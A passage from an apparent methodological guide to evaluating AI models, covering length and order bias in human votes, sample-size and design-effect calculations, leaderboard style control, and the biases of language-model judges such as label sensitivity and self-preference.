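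Length bias is harder to isolate than order bias, because a team can swap the order of two answers but can't change an answer's length without changing the answer. If the longer of two answers wins 62% of votes, it may be better, or people may like long answers. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that if every answer has its own unknown quality, no number of comparisons can separate that quality from a fixed feature such as length. In their tests with model judges, 26 times as many comparisons brought no improvement.

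A team can measure length bias by writing the same content in a short and a long version. Because the substance is the same, a consistent difference in win rates must come from the presentation. How the team lengthens the text also matters. In tests, model judges favored elaboration that sounded authoritative but marked down obvious filler, so a team that pads answers with filler could conclude that length itself lowers win rates.

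### How many votes an evaluation needs

To compare two groups of raters, such as a blind and a labelled one, the number of independent votes needed in each is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / δ²

*p* is the expected win rate and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 comes from a 5% significance level and the 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a difference of 5 points near 50%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.0025 = 1,568, or about 1,600 votes in each group. Halving the difference quadruples the required votes, so detecting 2.5 points takes over 6,000 in each group.

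Several votes from one rater count for less than independent ones, because they tend to be alike. If each rater gives *m* votes and any two of them correlate at ρ, the team must multiply the number of votes by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

If each rater casts five votes and votes from the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.4, so a study that would need 1,600 independent votes needs 2,240. The table shows how this number changes when each rater casts more votes.

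| Votes per rater | Votes needed per group | Raters needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 2,240 | 448 |
| 20 | 4,640 | 232 |
| 100 | 17,440 | 175 |

Going from 20 to 100 votes per rater reduces the number of raters needed by only 57 and almost quadruples the total votes. The team needs at least 160 raters per group however many votes each gives, because at this correlation one rater's votes are never worth more than ten independent ones. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, so a team should estimate its own from a pilot.

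In Haverals and Martin's experiment, 556 people cast five votes each, or about 927 votes per group. The published intervals are as wide as they would be for 927 independent votes. If each person's votes correlated at 0.1, the interval for the blind group would widen from 52.1–58.5% to about 51.5–59.1%. The blind group would still favor the AI passages, and the label effect is far too large to disappear.

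A team can account for repeat voters with a bootstrap. The team draws raters at random from its own data, allowing repeats, until it has as many as it started with, then refits the model to their votes. After a thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the estimates gives the confidence interval. Drawing individual votes would ignore the correlation between votes from the same rater. *What Wins a Vote?* had to draw individual comparisons because the French data contain no user identifiers. It also resampled whole weeks, which checks for changes over time but can't show whether a few busy users dominate.

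Measuring how one influence depends on another takes many votes. To find out whether a label shifts older raters by 5 points more than younger ones, a team needs about 3,100 independent votes in each of four groups, or about 12,400 in total. That is four times as many as it needs to detect a 5-point effect of the label itself.

### Controlling for length and formatting

Public leaderboards adjust for style statistically because they can't have visitors judge two versions of every answer. The best-known method is style control, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They added four features to the Bradley-Terry regression: an answer's length in tokens (the word fragments that models process) and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes the adjusted ranking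 as an estimate of what people would prefer if every model had the same style.

Each feature is measured as the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 scores 20/1,020 = 0.02, while 40 against 20 scores 20/60 = 0.33, because the same 20 tokens matter more in a short answer. The values are then put on a common scale so that their coefficients can be compared. *RSI Arena* lists Arena's 2024 coefficients as 0.249 for length and between 0.019 and 0.031 for the other three features. With that length coefficient, a length advantage of one standard deviation would raise an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 56%.

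Style control noticeably changed the order of Arena's leaderboard. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Style control has been the default view since May 2025, and Arena publishes text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without it. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) extended style control to emoji and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also controls for loading time.

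In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from one-to-one chats that it had turned into battles, and found that these votes favoured the model on the left. It added a term for this to the regression, along with the one for models from the same organisation as the model in the earlier chat. In August 2025, it had returned to the plain Bradley-Terry model as the default for its search leaderboard, because style affected votes on search answers differently.

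Coefficients from one setting may not suit another. *RSI Arena* had ten AI agents each train a model from the same starting point, then asked visitors to compare the results in two rounds of voting. Between the first round and the second, the coefficient for length rose from 0.169 to 0.394, and the coefficient for bold text fell from 0.223 to −0.007. The rounds had about 800 and 1,100 votes, so much of this change could be chance. The features also tend to occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. In the much larger French dataset, *What Wins a Vote?* found that a one-standard-deviation advantage in bold text went with 27% higher odds of winning when bold was the only feature in the regression. The figure was 19% with the other formatting features included, and 11% when length and language were also added.

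### When the control removes real quality

Arena's regression gets around Xu and colleagues' proof, which seems to rule out style control altogether, by giving each model one strength for all prompts. Because the same model writes longer answers to some prompts than to others, the regression can be used to test whether a model wins more often when its answer is unusually long for that model. This works as a correction only if the unusually long answers are no better than the short ones.

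The main objection to style control is that it can remove real quality along with bias, since long answers often are better. Li and colleagues raise this themselves, with the example of a step-by-step explanation that makes the answer to a reasoning question both longer and more accurate. Suppose each standard deviation of extra length adds 0.25 to a model's score, 0.20 because the content is more useful and 0.05 because the answer merely looks more impressive. The regression can't separate the two, so it attributes the full 0.25 to length. A model whose answers are typically one standard deviation longer than its rivals' then loses 0.25, although only 0.05 of that was bias.

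*RSI Arena* contains an example that fits this worry. One agent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, trained a model whose median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens between the two rounds. Even with style control, the model's gap to a reference model trained by NVIDIA shrank from 207 points to 35. A 61-token answer has little room for substance, so some of the gain probably came from added content. But answers also became about eight times longer, and style control may not have fully removed the effect of length on voters. These two effects can't be separated using the votes.

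Xu and colleagues tested whether the correction makes model judges better at picking out the best few answers when length and quality are correlated. It helped when quality and style were nearly unrelated, but the benefit shrank as the correlation grew, and the correction made the selection worse once the correlation passed a point between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. With a simulated judge that had no bias, the uncorrected model found 86% of the top answers and the corrected one found 79%.

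Adjusted rankings on real leaderboards show little sign of being closer to the truth. In *What Wins a Vote?*, adjusting for formatting, length and language together moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. The paper then compared the rankings with tests that don't rely on people's preferences. Across 38 models, the correlation with a broad index of capabilities was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 for the formatting-adjusted ranking and 0.635 for the fully adjusted ranking. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven tests, though each difference could be due to chance.

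These comparisons don't show that the raw ranking is right either. Most of the tests measure skills such as mathematics, science and coding, and a model can excel at those and still write bloated replies about a tenancy agreement. The comparison with the broad index also left out two of the largest rank changes, because the models involved had no matching score. On the French site's live leaderboard in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

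Defenders of style control can reply that the adjusted ranking measures something different from the raw one, and that a reader who sees both learns something from the difference. This is a good reason to publish the adjusted ranking but a weak reason to show it by default, since most readers will take the default as the corrected truth. *What Wins a Vote?* recommends printing the two side by side. A model's style hardly matters if it holds its place in both, but if it drops 30 places after adjustment, a team considering it should show raters the same content in two styles before interpreting the drop.

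A cheaper way to check a correction is to test it on a few answers that trusted experts have already ranked. The team applies the correction only if it brings the votes closer to the experts' ranking. In Xu and colleagues' version of this test, no harmful correction passed when there were ten or more such answers, although their sample can only show that such mistakes happen less than about 6% of the time.

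### What to report

Two careful teams can adjust the same votes differently, so readers need enough detail to redo the calculation. A team should report who the raters were, how it recruited and paid them, and whether any had a stake in the result. It should publish the exact instructions, labels and questions that raters saw. It should also report how often each model's answer appeared first, and the win rate in each order.

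A study should report how many votes each exclusion removes, because exclusions can remove a large part of the data. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, visitors cast 1,685 votes in ordinary battles. Of these, 1,291 remained after checks such as whether the voter had time to read both answers. Leaving out battles with web search, which Arena ranks separately, reduced the total to 795, fewer than half of the original votes. The paper also reports that voters passed 100 of 102 attention checks, in which one answer was off-topic. Arena said on its site in July 2025 that removing repeated prompts excluded around 10% of votes, and that it excluded less than 4% because users had tried to find out which model they were talking to.

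If the team asked raters to guess the source, it should report how many were right, wrong and unsure for each kind of text. It should report results separately for the blind and labelled groups and for each rater group, with the number of votes and raters behind each figure, and show adjusted results next to the raw ones. Where privacy allows, the team should release the individual votes with an anonymous code for each rater, so that others can account for raters who voted more than once. If the evaluation runs over several months, the team should also report the scores of any frozen reference model.

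As with the exclusion rules, the team should write down its planned adjustments before it sees any results.

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) introduced a standard five-section questionnaire for recording how an evaluation was done. Each sheet covers a single experiment, meaning one set of comparable systems judged under one design. The current version, *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025), has revised questions, clearer guidance and a tool for filling it in.

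*Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists 20 of the datasheet's questions and notes that researchers can answer most of the datasheet before the study begins. The listed questions cover the statistical power of the sample, the raters' background and training, what raters see, how freely they can set their pace, and how the team processes their responses. None covers whether raters could guess the source or what they expected of the system, so a team worried about those biases should add questions on both.

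Shimorina and Belz (2022), who developed the sheet, acknowledge that filling it in takes substantial extra work. For a quick internal test, a page with the instructions, the exclusions and the results by group and order is probably enough. A public ranking that buyers will rely on justifies the full sheet.

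## Whether language models can replace human raters

Many of the precautions described so far are needed because raters are people, but model judges have their own versions of the main human biases, and some are larger than the human ones. Model judges do have advantages over human raters. A model judge can rate thousands of answers in an hour, has no stake in a company's success, and isn't influenced by one pair when it rates the next.

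### Labels sway models too

Haverals and Martin gave their literary test to 13 models as well as to people. The models chose the AI passage 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with true labels and 64.1% with reversed labels. Swapping the labels therefore shifted the models' choices by 34.3 points towards the text labelled as human, compared with 13.7 points for people. The label term in the equation for one vote is about 0.72 for the models and 0.28 for people.

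Each of the 13 models had a larger label effect than the human average, and the plainer labels mentioned earlier didn't remove the effect. When 14 models judged passages written by all 14, the shift was 25.8 points.

A clear rule seemed to protect people from bias, but it didn't protect the models. In the exercise that bans the letter "e", models chose GPT-4's rule-breaking version in 29% of runs with true labels and 64% with reversed ones. GPT-4o Mini justified its choice by wrongly stating that the text left out the letter. Each condition had fewer than 40 runs. The experiment ended in June 2025, so newer models may well handle this exercise better.

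A judge's written reasons offer little safeguard either. Haverals and Martin compared the reasons the same model gave for the same two passages before and after they swapped the labels. When both explanations discussed whether a passage obeyed the exercise's rule, the model favoured a different passage in each about 30% of the time.

Newer models seem to show this bias on some questions but not others. Sun and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rate how far they trusted health answers. All eight gave higher ratings to answers labelled as human, as people did. Nahar and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate the logic of comments, and the labels made little difference. In people, the human label had raised ratings of fallacious comments by almost a point. Both studies used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the difference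 between their results is probably due to the task. Who wrote an answer is relevant to how far to trust it, but a reader can check an argument's logic from the text alone.

Replacing human raters with models was not clearly better than hiding the labels from the humans, even for judging logic. People who saw no label rated sound comments about 1.4 points higher than fallacious ones. The gap was 1.2 points for Gemini and about 0.7 for the other two models.

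A label can also identify work as the judge's own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models pick sets of 20 story ingredients from a shared list, then score such sets from 1 to 7. The models wrote no prose, so they had no writing style to recognise. Labelling a set "your own selection" instead of the work of "another language model" raised its score by an average of 0.43 points, regardless of which model had actually picked it.

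The effect was smaller with full research proposals, where the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a 10-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1. A team that asks a model to review a draft should therefore avoid calling it "your draft".

### Do models prefer their own answers?

The strongest recent evidence that language models favour their own answers comes from medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models from four developers answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without being shown which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

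Comparing how different judges rank the same answer separates self-preference from quality. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of their rivals, but the other judges also ranked them near the top, so that figure overstates its bias, which was 0.97 positions.

Showing the models' names slightly weakened the effect, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions on a subset of 200 questions. Hiding names, which works well for human raters, therefore does almost nothing to reduce this bias. This seems to conflict with the effect of the "own" label in Chae and colleagues' experiment, but a judge may respond to the words "your own" more readily than it connects a product name with itself.

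Some apparent self-preference is poor judgement. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which answer is right, and will then sometimes pick its own wrong answer by chance. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference remained after the swap, so that share did not depend on whose answer it was. The rest was concentrated in certain models and tasks. The judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

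This kind of uncertainty probably doesn't explain the medical result. A judge that ranks at random places every answer near the middle of the list on average. That would raise a weak model's answers but lower Claude Opus 5's, because other judges placed its answers near the top. Opus ranked its own answers even higher than those judges did.

Other evidence suggests that models share a preference for model-written text, rather than each preferring its own. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI AI Bias*, asked models to choose between products described by a person and by a model. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed a later version of the experiment, in which the same five models wrote and judged descriptions of products, research papers and films. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did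 so 36% of the time.

Żatuchin found that models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, given how appealing each writer's text was and how much each judge liked model-written text in general. That difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment would probably have detected a preference of 3.4 points or more for a model's own text, but it could have missed a smaller one. The models it tested are also now old.

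The models that judged medical answers may have favoured their own partly because they agreed with them. If a model rates one drug as the best choice, it will recommend that drug and then favour answers that do the same. In the product test, the human and model descriptions were based on the same facts, so there was little to disagree about. Human raters have a similar bias towards answers that repeat their own views. But the doctors haven't finished reviewing the medical answers, so it isn't yet known how often a judge was right to prefer its own.

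A hospital that wants to compare a model's discharge letters with doctors' letters can avoid self-preference by using judge models from other companies. A shared preference among models for model-written prose is a more serious problem, because those judges may still have it.

### How often verdicts reverse

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models compare summaries of 200 *Guardian* science articles. Each model judged every pair in both orders and had to pick a winner. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model and the layout of the prompt. People changed fewer than 10% of their verdicts after a swap in the Indian-language study described earlier, but the *Guardian* summaries were very similar and may have been harder to tell apart.

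The judges usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt, so moving the article from before the summaries to after them could turn a preference for the first summary into a preference for the second. Allowing a verdict of "equal" and asking the judge to assess each criterion separately cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. The longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons before the researchers controlled for length, and 57% once all summaries had to meet the same length target.

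Order effects vary widely between judges, even among newer models. In *BayesJudge* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no order bias, while Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second answer. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), where models decided legal disputes, reversing the order of the two sides changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials.

Some reversals are not caused by order. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that judges sometimes change their verdict when given the same prompt again, so a team should repeat some comparisons without swapping the answers. The way software reads the verdict also affects how often verdicts reverse. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) studied 924 comparisons in which the judge's reply did not begin with a choice. Forcing a verdict from the first word fragment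 produced reversals in 89.7% of these comparisons, compared with 47.5% when the judge could finish its reply.

Order bias is still easier to handle in models than in people, because a team can run the same model on every pair in both orders without the first verdict affecting the second. Reversals also help identify unreliable verdicts. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four model judges' verdicts in the original order matched the reference answer on 60% to 69% of pairs with stable verdicts, but on only 47% to 51% of pairs whose verdicts reversed, which is about chance. A team should count those pairs as ties or pass them to people.

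### Why agreement with people is not enough

The usual case for replacing human raters is that models agree with them. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior--and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews this research and concludes that, on subjective questions, well-prompted model judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with one another. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) argues that such comparisons often favour the model. With a fairer human baseline, people did better than the models on all three benchmarks it examined.

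A model judge that is less accurate than a human rater can still look better if its agreement with a majority of people is compared with the agreement between two people. Suppose each person identifies the better of two answers 80% of the time, a model judge does so 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. Two people will agree on 68% of pairs, but the judge will agree with the majority of three people on 70%, because a majority is more reliable than one person. The fair comparison is with a fourth person, who would match the majority 74% of the time.

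Even a fair comparison with human raters can't validate a language model judge that shares their bias. Suppose a model's discharge letter is better than the doctor's in 60 of 100 pairs, but raters who see the authorship labels choose the doctor's letter in 20 of those 60, so the model gets 40 wins instead of 60. A judge with the same label bias agrees with the raters on all 100 pairs, while an unbiased judge agrees on only 80, so a team that chose its judge by agreement would pick the biased one.

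Ghafouri and colleagues argue that high agreement with human ratings means nothing if those ratings are invalid. They recommend checking whether a judge's verdicts change with the wording of the question. A team can also swap the labels or the order, or insert known errors. These tests can show that a judge is biased even when people have the same bias.

Training could be one source of shared biases. Sun and colleagues suggest that models may learn to rely on source labels from human preference data, but their experiment doesn't test this.

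### Dividing the work between models and people

Models are most useful for finding errors that someone can check. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a model and six people judged whether replies broke specific rules. The model agreed with people 86.7% of the time, and people agreed with one another 88.9% of the time. For hospital discharge letters, a model could compare every dose with the patient's notes and quote any mismatch for a pharmacist to confirm. The hospital should first put wrong doses in test letters to find out how many the model misses.

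People should still judge preferences, such as which letter is kinder or easier to follow. A model can predict what patients will like, but checking the prediction requires asking them.

Using several judges reduces the influence of any one model's quirks. In the medical study, replacing one judge with the full panel of eight would cut the average self-preference bonus from 1.22 positions to about 0.15, because only one of the eight rankings would come from the model that wrote the answer. An even simpler option is to exclude judges made by any company whose model is being compared.

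A panel helps much less with errors that its members share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the errors of nine model judges had an average correlation of 0.391. Like repeated votes from one rater, correlated judges add less information than independent ones, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions, so even a unanimous verdict can be wrong. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) warns that adding judges and reversing the presentation order do not remove shared biases. Its model judges' ratings of verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with text length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

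### Calibrating the judge with a blind human sample

A small set of human ratings can correct a model judge's average bias. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the basic design, in which the judge rates a large set of answers and both the judge and people rate a smaller one. Suppose the judge prefers a model's discharge letter in 62% of 5,000 pairs. On another 400 pairs, the judge prefers it in 61% and blind human raters in 54%. The judge overstates the win rate by about 7 points, so the corrected rate is 55%.

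The 5,000 extra verdicts make the estimate more precise only if the judge and the raters agree on enough individual pairs. If they disagree on 10% of pairs, the margin of error is about 3.3 points, compared with 4.9 from the 400 human ratings alone. If they disagree on 25%, it is about 5.0 points, so adding the judge's verdicts does not improve precision.

A poor judge can even make the estimate worse. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that standard corrections based on raw judge scores did considerably worse than ignoring the judge on two public benchmarks. Using as few as 100 human labels to convert the judge's scores to a more accurate scale largely eliminated the loss.

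A team that uses a language model as a judge needs human ratings for a sample of outputs from each model it compares, because the judge may overrate one model by 7 points and another by 2. The sample should also cover the kinds of prompts in the full evaluation. If the judge rates short letters accurately but overrates long ones, a correction based on short letters will leave the scores for long letters too high.

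Hiding the judge's verdicts from the human raters is especially important here. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) cites experiments in which people who saw a model's answer first tended to conform to it, even when it was clearly wrong. Ratings that conform to the judge's verdicts would make the judge look accurate and hide the bias the sample is supposed to measure.

Morabito and colleagues took such precautions when they had three human raters check GPT-5's scores for participants' work. The raters did not know which model the participant had used, how the researchers had described it or what score GPT-5 had given. The researchers also compared human and GPT-5 scores separately for work done with OpenAI's models and with Anthropic's, in case GPT-5 favoured work done with OpenAI's models.
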